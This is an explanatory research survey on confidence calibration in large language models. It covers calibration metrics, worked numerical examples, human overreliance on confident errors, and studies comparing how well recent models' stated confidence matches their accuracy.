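# Research priorities for calibrating confidence in large language models

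## What does it mean for a language model's confidence to be calibrated?

A language model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Similarly, if a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 30% of them. A model is overconfident if its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if its confidence is lower.

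### Where a model's probabilities come from

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might put 0.90 on "Canberra", 0.06 on "Sydney" and the rest on all other tokens.

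The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, even when every token is likely. Ten tokens at 0.95 each multiply to about 0.60. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) explains that researchers often correct for length by taking the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens, which here gives 0.95. The same answer can therefore have a confidence of 0.60 or 0.95, and neither is necessarily the probability that the answer is true. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) attributes this mismatch to the training objective, which is to predict the next token, not to estimate whether a finished answer is correct.

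Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the training procedure adjusts the model to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning (RL), which usually comes last, the model produces its own answers and the procedure adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward. The reward may reflect which answers human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or the result of an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Post-training usually refers to everything after pretraining.

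The stages of training seem to affect calibration differently. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, while instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even when they raise accuracy.

### The formal definition

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote down the definition that later work on language models took over. In the terms used here, a model is perfectly calibrated if

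P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1.

A language model's confidence is calibrated if, for every confidence level c, the fraction of answers given with that confidence that are correct is c. For example, we expect 80 out of 100 answers given with 80% confidence to be correct.

If a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 independent questions at 80% confidence, the expected number of correct answers is 80. It will get exactly 80 right only about one time in ten, and anything from 72 to 88 would be unremarkable. Calibration is a property of a large collection of answers, so a single wrong answer at 80% confidence is no evidence of miscalibration. Guo and colleagues add that perfect calibration is impossible in practice and can't be confirmed from a finite sample, since confidence can take any value and few answers share exactly the same one. Researchers therefore group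 answers of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

Calibration is also defined over a particular distribution of questions, so a model can be well calibrated on trivia but badly calibrated on contract law.

### Confident errors

Calibration is measured as an average over all of a model's answers. The people who act on those answers are harmed specifically by confident errors, which are wrong answers given with confidence above a stated threshold, such as 90%.

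The number of high-confidence errors depends on the threshold for high confidence, so the threshold has to be explicit. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, set theirs at 9 on a scale of 1 to 10. In early 2026 they tested three consumer services on 60 cases in Indian contract law and computed the High-Confidence Error Rate, their term for the share of all cases that a system got wrong while rating its own confidence at 9 or more. The rate was 31.7% (19 cases) for Meta AI, 15.0% (9 cases) for Perplexity and 6.7% (4 cases) for ChatGPT running GPT-5.2. These counts are small, and the prompt told each system to act as a senior jurist and deliver a definitive verdict, which John and colleagues concede may have raised the confidence ratings.

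The choice of denominator matters just as much. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured what share of a model's strongly worded answers ("I am 100% sure it is...") were wrong. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the share was about 15% across five languages. Dividing the same errors by all questions can give a very different rate. If a model uses strong wording on only 10 questions out of 1,000 and gets 5 of the 10 wrong, its confident errors are 50% of its confident answers but only 0.5% of all questions.

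A perfectly calibrated model can still make confident errors. Calibration guarantees only that fewer than one in ten of the answers given with more than 90% confidence are wrong. Reducing that error rate further requires a model that answers more accurately, abstains (declines to answer) on questions it would probably get wrong, or assigns confidence that better separates right answers from wrong ones.

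### Four places to read confidence

So far "confidence" has meant any number attached to an answer. In practice researchers take it from four places.

- Token probabilities are the numbers that the model computes while generating the answer, read off at one decisive token or combined over many.
- Stated confidence is the percentage or phrase of certainty that the model writes alongside its answer, usually because a prompt asks for one.
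- Agreement between repeated samples is the share of, say, ten separate answers to the same question that coincide.
- Internal activations are the intermediate values inside the network, from which a probe, a small trained classifier, can predict whether the answer is correct.

Methods for measuring a model's confidence require different levels of access. Anyone who can prompt the model can ask it for a percentage or ask the same question ten times. Token probabilities are available only where the provider exposes them, and reading activations requires the model's weights. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, sort the methods by access into "black-box" and "white-box" signals.

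A model can be well calibrated on one of these four signals and poorly calibrated on another. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that, even for the same answers, whether stated confidence or token probability looks better can change with the method of comparison. A claim that a model "is calibrated" is therefore incomplete without the signal and the questions it applies to.

### Accuracy, discrimination and honesty

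People often confuse calibration with three other good properties. The invented models in the table, each answering 100 questions, show how the first two differ from calibration. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

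| Confidence the model states | Right answers | Calibrated? | AUROC | Confident errors (above 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | 70 | Yes | 0.50 | 0 |
| 25% every time, picking at random from four options | 25 | Yes | 0.50 | 0 |
| 99% every time | 90 | No, overconfident | 0.50 | 10 |
| 99% when right, 95% when wrong | 70 | No, overconfident | 1.00 | 30 |
| 98% on 50 questions (49 right), 42% on the other 50 (21 right) | 70 | Yes | 0.83 | 1 |

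Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that picks at random among four options and always states 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though it has no relevant knowledge. A model that always states 99% confidence but is right 90% of the time is overconfident. Real networks can also be more accurate but worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a small image classifier with an older design to a much deeper modern one. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

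Discrimination depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so shifting every confidence by the same amount does not change AUROC, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. A model that states 99% when right and 95% when wrong discriminates perfectly but is very poorly calibrated. A user who knew this pattern could catch every mistake with a cut-off at 97%, but one who took 95% at face value would catch none. Relabelling the numbers can fix this model's calibration, given enough past answers to learn the new labels from. It would not help users find the mistakes of a model that always states 70%, because every answer gets the same confidence.

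Most people would want the model in the last row, even though it makes one confident error and the 70% model makes none. A model can avoid confident errors entirely by never giving a confident answer, so the number of confident errors means little without the number of confident right answers. Here the model in the last row has 49 and the 70% model has 0.

Honesty is harder to define for a machine, but one workable definition is that the confidence a model expresses matches its internal confidence. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) call this match "faithful calibration" in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of research on models' self-assessment, and note that it can differ from calibration to accuracy. By this definition, a model can honestly report confidence that is too high or too low.

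Missing definitions produce errors of roughly this kind. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, describe a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" covers only the names in an attached exhibit. When asked whether the distributor must report misuse of a similar name that is not in the exhibit, GPT-5.6-terra answers correctly with the definition but incorrectly without it, because the clause also makes sense with the ordinary meaning of the word. Wu and Xiao also gave another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, 761 multiple-choice questions about invented workplace vocabularies without the definitions. It got 229 wrong. They then drew ten more answers to each question, and on 93 of those 229 all ten repeated the same wrong answer. If repeated agreement is any guide to internal confidence, a high stated confidence on those 93 would accurately reflect the model's internal confidence,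 even though the answers are wrong.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes the opposite failure in small instruction-tuned models (3 to 9 billion parameters). They state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, even though their internal activations carry useful information about confidence. Better reporting could fix this, but it wouldn't help with the trademark question, where the model lacks the fact that would have lowered its confidence.

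### Why the confident errors matter most

People tend to check a wrong answer when the model expresses doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities with only the opening words of a model's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. People chose to rely on it nearly 90% of the time when it opened with phrases such as "I'm certain it's", and to look the answer up about 90% of the time when it opened with an expression of uncertainty. They relied on plain statements with no marker of confidence about as often as on emphatic ones.

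The contrast is probably starker than in ordinary life, since looking something up had no downside for these participants. Rathi and colleagues found lower reliance on strongly worded answers, about 65%, among bilingual speakers. They estimate the risk by multiplying reliance by the error rate. For GPT-4o in English, that is 66% times 11%, so about 7% of strongly worded answers would be both wrong and relied on.

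Readers are also poor at judging from the content whether an answer is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read GPT-3.5's explanations and estimate how likely its answers were to be correct. Their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59, little better than chance. The model's own token probabilities, which the readers did not see, had an AUROC of 0.75.

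This evidence is limited because most of these studies record whether people accept an answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of the field, finds that few measure whether people check it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment that did measure checking. It gave 192 people medical questions with a model's answers and let them click links or search the web. Showing a separate uncertainty score for each step of the reasoning made people check less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no scores. None of the uncertainty displays significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers. Showing uncertainty therefore doesn't always lead people to check an answer, although presenting the answer as certain is still a poor way to encourage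 checking.

A program that sends every answer below 90% confidence to a human reviewer will let through every error the model makes with higher confidence. Wu and Xiao compare such a filter to a teacher who rechecks only the answers where a student hesitated. Asking the model again doesn't help much. In their experiment, a majority vote over ten extra samples was still wrong on 142 of the 229 questions the model had first missed. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) concludes that confidence is best used as a trigger for outside verification, but a confident error would not trigger it. Such errors are more serious in agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by calling tools and acting on the results, often with nobody monitoring them. Lin and colleagues write that agents make mistakes early, confidently and irreversibly, before a checker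 can catch them.

Research on calibration has to answer three questions. The first is what to measure, since a model can score very well on calibration yet be useless at discriminating between right and wrong answers, or avoid all confident errors by never committing to an answer. The second is what to change: the training, the way a model turns internal signals into a stated number, or the checks around it. The third is what to study first, because money, computing power and researchers' time are limited.

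## How is calibration measured, and where do the measures mislead?

Researchers measure how well a model's confidence is calibrated in at least half a dozen ways, and which of two models does better can depend on the measure. For example, suppose two hypothetical models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. Model A states 60% confidence every time. Model B states 95% confidence on 60 questions and gets 54 of them right. It states 30% on the other 40 and gets 6 right.

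Model A is perfectly calibrated, while Model B is overconfident. Answers that Model B gives with 95% confidence are right 90% of the time, and those it gives with 30% confidence are right only 15% of the time. Most users would still prefer Model B, because they can use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

### The formulas

In the formulas below, N is the number of answers, c is the confidence in an answer, and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

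Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin b they take the gap between the average confidence, conf(b), and the share of right answers, acc(b). They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the bin, n(b):

ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Model A's predictions all fall in one bin, where the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero, so its ECE is 0. Model B's predictions fall in two bins, so its ECE is 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.15 − 0.30| = 0.09.

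ECE does not show the direction of the error. For that, researchers use the signed calibration bias, which is average confidence minus accuracy:

bias = (1/N) Σ (c − z)

A positive bias means overconfidence. Model B's bias is +0.09, the same size as its ECE, because it is overconfident in both bins. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the bias but not in the ECE. If a model assigns 90% confidence to half its answers and gets 80% of them right, and assigns 50% to the other half and gets 60% right, its bias is 0 but its ECE is 0.10.

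The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − z)²

Lower is better. A wrong answer at 95% contributes 0.9025 to the sum and a right one 0.0025. Model A scores 0.24 and Model B 0.1155. Meteorologists have long split this score into three terms, where acc is the overall accuracy:

Brier = calibration term − resolution + base-rate term

- calibration term = Σ (n(b)/N) × (conf(b) − acc(b))²
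- resolution = Σ (n(b)/N) × (acc(b) − acc)²
- base-rate term = acc × (1 − acc)

The split is exact when all answers in a bin have the same confidence. Resolution is high when answers are mostly right in some bins and mostly wrong in others. Model B's answers are 90% right in one bin and 15% right in the other, which gives it a resolution of 0.135. Model A has only one bin, so its resolution is 0.

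Log loss replaces the square with a logarithm:

log loss = −(1/N) Σ [z ln c + (1 − z) ln(1 − c)]

The Brier score and log loss differ most on confident errors. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under log loss. At 99.99% confidence, the Brier penalty is still just under 1, while the log loss has doubled to 9.2, and at 100% the log loss is infinite.

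Both are proper scoring rules: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability, which is why researchers use them as training rewards. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected Brier score for stating c is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, at c = p. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, because a model can get an ECE of 0 by stating its overall accuracy for every answer, even if some answers are more likely to be right than others.

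The formula for AUROC counts pairs of one right and one wrong answer:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Model B has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,836 of them and ties in 528, so the AUROC is 0.875.

A risk-coverage curve shows what happens if a user accepts only answers above some confidence threshold t:

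coverage(t) = share of all answers with c ≥ t

risk(t) = share of those accepted answers that are wrong

For Model B, accepting only answers with 95% confidence gives 60% coverage and 10% risk, while accepting every answer gives 100% coverage and 40% risk. Model A's risk is 40% at any coverage, because its confidence gives no basis for choosing among answers. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises this relationship in one number, where lower is better.

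| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.09 |
| Signed bias | 0 | +0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.1155 |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.0105 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.135 |
| Base-rate term | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Log loss | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| AURC (ties in random order) | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Confident errors (above 90%) | 0 | 6 |
| Confident right answers | 0 | 54 |

Model A scores better than Model B on ECE, bias and confident errors, but worse on the Brier score, log loss, AUROC and AURC. A model that is never confident makes no confident errors, so the confident-error rate should be reported with coverage, which here means the share of questions answered with more than 90% confidence. Coverage is 60% for Model B and 0% for Model A.

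Leaving out coverage also makes it easy to report a false improvement. Suppose a developer relabels Model B's 95% confidence as 90% and its 30% as 15%. The ECE falls to 0, and so does the number of confident errors, since 90% is not above the threshold. But the model still gives the same 40 wrong answers, and the 54 right answers that counted as confident no longer do.

### Low ECE with little information

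Real confidence signals can behave like Model A. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three signals from small models in Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family: stated confidence, agreement among ten sampled answers, and a probe that predicts from the model's activations whether its sampled answers will agree. The table gives the results, after recalibration, on 842 factual and mathematical questions that had all three signals.

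| Signal | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 15 bins | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE and the worst Brier score. It stays close to the models' overall accuracy of 28%, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset it never exceeds 50%. With a 90% threshold, those nine would show no confident errors because they would have no confident answers. Agreement has twice the ECE of stated confidence but also twice the resolution.

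*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that uniformly high confidence can also produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. For example, a model that always reports 99% confidence and is right 97% of the time has an ECE of only 0.02, but on 1,000 questions it makes 30 errors, all at 99% confidence.

### Bins and small samples

The number of bins can change which signal looks best calibrated. In the table above, the probe's ECE matches that of stated confidence with ten bins but is clearly worse with fifteen, although the answers and confidences don't change.

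Wide bins can hide errors that cancel. Suppose a model's confidence is 62% on each of 50 questions and it gets 41 right, while its confidence is 68% on each of another 50 and it gets 24 right. With ten bins, all 100 answers fall between 60% and 70%. Average confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into separate bins, each with a gap of 20 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.20.

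Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each holds few answers and chance alone produces gaps. ECE takes the absolute value of every gap, so these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers spread evenly over ten bins, its measured ECE will average about 0.10. With 1,000 answers it will still average about 0.03. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) repeatedly drew subsets of 50 to 500 items from WinoBias, a test of gender bias, and found that ECE varied substantially more between small subsets than between large ones.

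Researchers have several remedies. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses bins that hold equal numbers of answers, so that none is nearly empty. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) tests, among other choices, setting the number of bins to the cube root of the number of answers (ten bins for 1,000 answers). *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECESweep, which adds bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next.

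None of these measures suits stated confidence very well, because models use so few different numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values accounted for 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. Ten bins with equal numbers of answers would split those identical values arbitrarily across about seven bins. Reporting accuracy at each common value is simpler, and a user learns more from "right 79% of the time when it gives 100" than from an ECE.

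### Comparing models with different accuracy

Even with perfect binning, a difference between two models' calibration scores can mostly reflect their accuracy. Suppose two models always give 95% confidence, and one is right 70% of the time and the other 90%. Their ECEs are 0.25 and 0.05, and their Brier scores 0.27 and 0.09. The more accurate model looks much better calibrated, although both give the same confidence for every answer.

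Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, argue that this confounds many published comparisons. Across 40 combinations of model pair and dataset, they found a correlation of −0.67 between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE. They propose a framework called ACE (Accuracy-Controlled Evaluation), which compares two models in three ways:

- Instance-aligned comparison keeps only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong. In their experiments this retained a median of 78% of questions.
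- Distribution-aligned comparison keeps every question but reweights the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. To bring a model from 90% down to 70%, each right answer gets a weight of 0.7/0.9 and each wrong answer a weight of 0.3/0.1.
- Candidate-aligned comparison has both models rate the same pool of answers, including each other's.

In the example of two models that always say 95%, reweighting raises the stronger model's ECE to 0.25 and the apparent advantage disappears.

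They then looked for ranking reversals, where the model with the better raw score has the worse score under ACE. They compared small and large models from three families: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight models. Between 0% and 53% of rankings reversed, depending on the confidence signal, the metric and the type of comparison. They also compared models in "thinking" mode, where the model reasons at length before answering, with the same models in non-thinking or low-effort mode. For stated confidence, reversal rates reached 60% under distribution alignment and 50% under instance alignment. The highest rate, 65%, was for agreement between samples under candidate alignment.

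Across both kinds of comparison, the model with the better raw ECE kept its lead under all three methods in only 28% of 120 cases. Reversals were noticeably more common when the models' accuracies differed by more than 10 points. The median reversal persisted in 92% of resamples of the questions, so most reversals were not just sampling noise.

These results are good evidence that a lower raw ECE does not establish better confidence judgements. They are weaker evidence that the larger or thinking models are actually worse, because controlling for accuracy introduces its own distortion. Suppose one model always gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, and another always gives 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. If we reweight the stronger model's answers to 60% accuracy while leaving its confidence at 90%, its ECE becomes 0.30, and it appears much worse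 calibrated than the other. The method assumes that confidence on right answers, and on wrong answers, would stay the same if accuracy changed, but a well-calibrated model would become less confident on harder questions.

The instance-aligned comparison is still useful for studying confident errors, because it isolates the questions both models get wrong. If one model states 95% on those questions and the other 50%, accuracy can't explain the difference. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested only open models, and did not establish whether their rankings predict which model is better at deciding when to abstain.

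### One answer or many

So far this section has considered only one model answer per question. But language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. If it answers a question correctly on 70 of 100 attempts, should its confidence be 70%?

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish two targets. Response calibration concerns the particular answer the user received, which is either right or wrong. Capability calibration concerns the model's expected accuracy on the question, which is 70% here. For capability, they replace the outcome z in the Brier score with this expected accuracy, μ:

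capability Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − μ)²

If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, a confidence of 70% on every attempt gets a perfect capability score of 0. Its average response-level Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The difference equals the variance of the outcome, 0.7 × 0.3, and Yang, Wu and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A perfect checker that gave 100% to right answers and 0% to wrong ones would score 0 at the response level and 0.21 on capability.

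The right target depends on the decision. Capability matters when someone is deciding how many attempts to make or whether to send the question to another model. For example, the researchers tried to predict whether Qwen3-8B would solve each of a set of mathematics problems at least once in 64 attempts. Predictions based on whether one sampled answer was right had a mean squared error of 0.154, compared with 0.013 for a probe trained to estimate capability. When a user is about to act on one answer, the response level matters, and confident errors are failures at that level.

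Measuring capability accurately takes many samples per question. Yang, Wu and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question, which still leaves a standard error of almost 5 percentage points when the true accuracy is 70%. Agreement between samples can't replace this measurement, because samples can agree on a wrong answer. On the 93 workplace-vocabulary questions to which DeepSeek V4 Flash kept giving the same wrong answer, agreement was 100% and measured capability was 0%.

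### Scoring the decision to answer

ECE and AUROC don't account for how much harm a wrong answer does. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) derives the Behavioral Alignment Score from the choice between using an answer and abstaining. Each user has a risk threshold t between 0 and 1. Using a right answer earns 1 point, using a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining earns 0. Using a wrong answer therefore loses 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9.

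With these payoffs, it is worth using an answer exactly when its probability of being right is at least t. The user doesn't know that probability, so the score assumes that they use the answer whenever c ≥ t. BAS averages the result over all thresholds, with equal weight on each. Integrating from 0 to c gives the score for one answer:

- right answer: c
- wrong answer: c + ln(1 − c)

A higher BAS is better, and abstaining on everything scores 0. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence c, the expected score is c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c). Its derivative, 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − c), is zero at c = p, so BAS rewards truthful confidence, as the Brier score and log loss do.

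Unlike log loss, BAS treats overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Under log loss, a right answer given with 1% confidence and a wrong answer given with 99% confidence both receive a penalty of 4.6. Under BAS, the right answer scores 0.01 and the wrong one scores −3.6.

Model A has a BAS of 0.23 and Model B has a BAS of 0.39. If Model B output 99.9% confidence instead of 95%, its AUROC would not change and its Brier score would rise only from 0.116 to 0.120, but its BAS would fall to 0.18, below Model A's. Model B's log loss would still be slightly better than Model A's, at 0.61 against 0.67.

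Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested twelve models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (68.1% and 68.8%) and AURC (0.75 and 0.74). But their BAS was −2.97 and −1.26 respectively, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers with confidence close to 100%. This is better evidence than the paper's invented example of two models with equal ECE, because that example averages |c − z| over single answers. This average is not the standard ECE, and it would give the perfectly calibrated Model A an error of 0.48.

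There are good reasons not to rely on BAS alone. A wrong answer at 100% confidence would receive an infinite penalty, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, which limits the loss to 8.2 points. A cap of 99.9999% would make it 12.8. When models often say 100%, their scores depend heavily on this arbitrary cap. BAS also correlated strongly with log loss across the models tested, which were rarely underconfident, so in practice it may provide little information beyond log loss.

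BAS can also improve greatly while confidence remains barely informative. Wu and colleagues recalibrated Llama 3.3 with isotonic regression, which uses past answers to map each stated confidence to an observed accuracy without reversing the ranking. Its ECE on SimpleQA fell from 68.1% to 1.5%, and its BAS rose from −2.97 to 0.024. But Llama was right on only 19.4% of these questions, and stating 19.4% every time would have scored about 0.020. Recalibration prevented heavily penalized errors but left confidence hardly more useful than a constant.

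### The dispute over the Brier score

Researchers disagree about whether the Brier score should be the main summary of calibration. Hendrycks and a co-author advise against it in a forum post on research areas in AI safety. They want to support work that improves safety without simply making models more capable, and the Brier score correlates much more strongly with accuracy than expected calibration error (ECE) does. A better Brier score might therefore reflect only a more capable model. They recommend measures that separate over- and underconfidence from accuracy.

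ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, provide an example of the problem, although they favour the Brier score. They use it as the headline measure of calibration for 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. A perfectly calibrated guesser, which always says 25%, would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103, which is much better, even though it was underconfident in all four categories of question. The comparison shows that Claude's answers and confidence are more useful than guessing, but not that they are better calibrated.

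Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, point out that a perfectly calibrated system can be useless and that a somewhat miscalibrated one can still support good decisions. Reporting ECE and accuracy separately doesn't show which system to choose when one has the better ECE and the other the better accuracy. A proper scoring rule combines both aspects in a way that reflects the loss from decisions made with the probabilities. They would use calibration measures only during development, to find out whether recalibration would help. For Model B, perfect recalibration would improve the Brier score by 0.0105, the score's calibration term.

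Ferrer and Ramos have the stronger argument about choosing a system, but Hendrycks and the co-author are right that a Brier score alone doesn't measure calibration. Switching to ECE doesn't fully solve their problem, because accuracy affects ECE too, as shown by the two models whose answers are always assigned 95% confidence. Reporting the Brier score with its three terms addresses most of both sides' concerns. The objection to the Brier score is also much weaker when researchers compare two confidence methods on the same set of answers, because accuracy is then fixed and any improvement has to come from the confidence.

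Neither the Brier score nor expected calibration error (ECE) gives much extra weight to errors made with near certainty. The Brier score hardly changes when a model raises its stated confidence from 95% to 99.9%, and ECE gives a 10-point gap between confidence and accuracy the same weight at 99% confidence as at 50%.

### What to report about confident errors

An adequate report includes at least the number of right and wrong answers above a stated confidence threshold, the number of each below it, and the number of abstentions. These counts are enough to calculate accuracy, coverage and the confident-error rate with either denominator. They also show whether a method reduced confident errors by correcting them, lowering the confidence or declining to answer.

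The counts still can't distinguish Model A from a relabelled Model B, so the table adds the error rate at a fixed coverage, using the 60 most confident answers. Neither model abstains.

| Model | Right, above 90% | Wrong, above 90% | Right, 90% or below | Wrong, 90% or below | Error rate at 60% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| B | 54 | 6 | 6 | 34 | 10% |
| B relabelled (90% and 15%) | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 10% |

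Relabelling confidence scores without changing their order does not change the error rate at 60% coverage. A method that lowers this error rate has either improved the answers or made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the accuracy figure shows which. ECE or the Brier score can help diagnose the cause, but neither can replace the error rate and accuracy.

A study needs many confident answers to estimate precisely how often they are wrong. Six errors in 60 confident answers is an error rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 20%. Even zero errors in 60 would be compatible with a true rate of 5%. A study comparing two systems needs about 430 confident answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 5%.

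## How well calibrated are current models?

The best models of late 2026 answer far more questions correctly than those of two years ago, but models still tend to state too much confidence on questions that are hard for them, and many state too little on easy ones. The evidence is uneven because the most careful study covers models from 2024 and 2025, while the clearest figures for the newest models count wrong answers and abstentions but not confidence.

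### A study of eleven models

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested five "reasoning" models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and six ordinary chat models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses before seeing the results.

Each model answered the same six sets of questions and stated its confidence as a probability. On multiple-choice questions, it gave a probability for every option, and the researchers used the probability of its preferred option as its confidence. In one set, HaluEval, the model was instead given an answer, which was right about half the time, and stated only how likely that answer was to be right.

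Overall, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. That 9-point gap depends heavily on the mix of tests. For every set except LifeEval, the table gives averages over the eleven models, calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science trivia) | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% | −12 |
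| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| HaluEval (judging a given answer) | 52% | 69% | +17 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues describe their evidence of it in AI as novel, although *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence* (2025) had already found underconfidence on easy tasks and overconfidence on hard ones.

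The difficulty of a test depends on the model. On the logic puzzles, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and the two Gemini 2.5 models were right at least 95% of the time, and their confidence averaged 94%. The other seven models were right 37% of the time but stated 78% confidence, accounting for nearly all the overconfidence on that test.

The researchers kept only questions that every model answered in a usable form, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", because they had no rule for scoring such replies. This probably makes the models look slightly more confident than they were.

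### LifeEval

Trivia and logic puzzles differ in more than difficulty, so the table can't show that difficulty causes the gap. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. They described a person to the model by sex and minimum age, such as an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guessed the person's age at death and stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

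US life tables supply the true probability. Let q(i) be the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age, and let S(i) be the chance of surviving from the minimum age a to age i. A guess of k with a margin of r years is then right with probability

p = Σ S(i) × q(i), summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

where S(i) = (1 − q(a)) × (1 − q(a+1)) × … × (1 − q(i−1)).

The best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average. Ten of the models reached 53% to 55%, and Llama 3.1 8B reached 48%. Since nearly all of them guessed about equally well, differences in their calibration come almost entirely from the confidence they stated.

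When the margin widened from 1 year to 20 years, the models' average stated confidence rose from 34.2% to 80.5%. This increase was too small, because the true probability rose from 9.6% to 92.0%.

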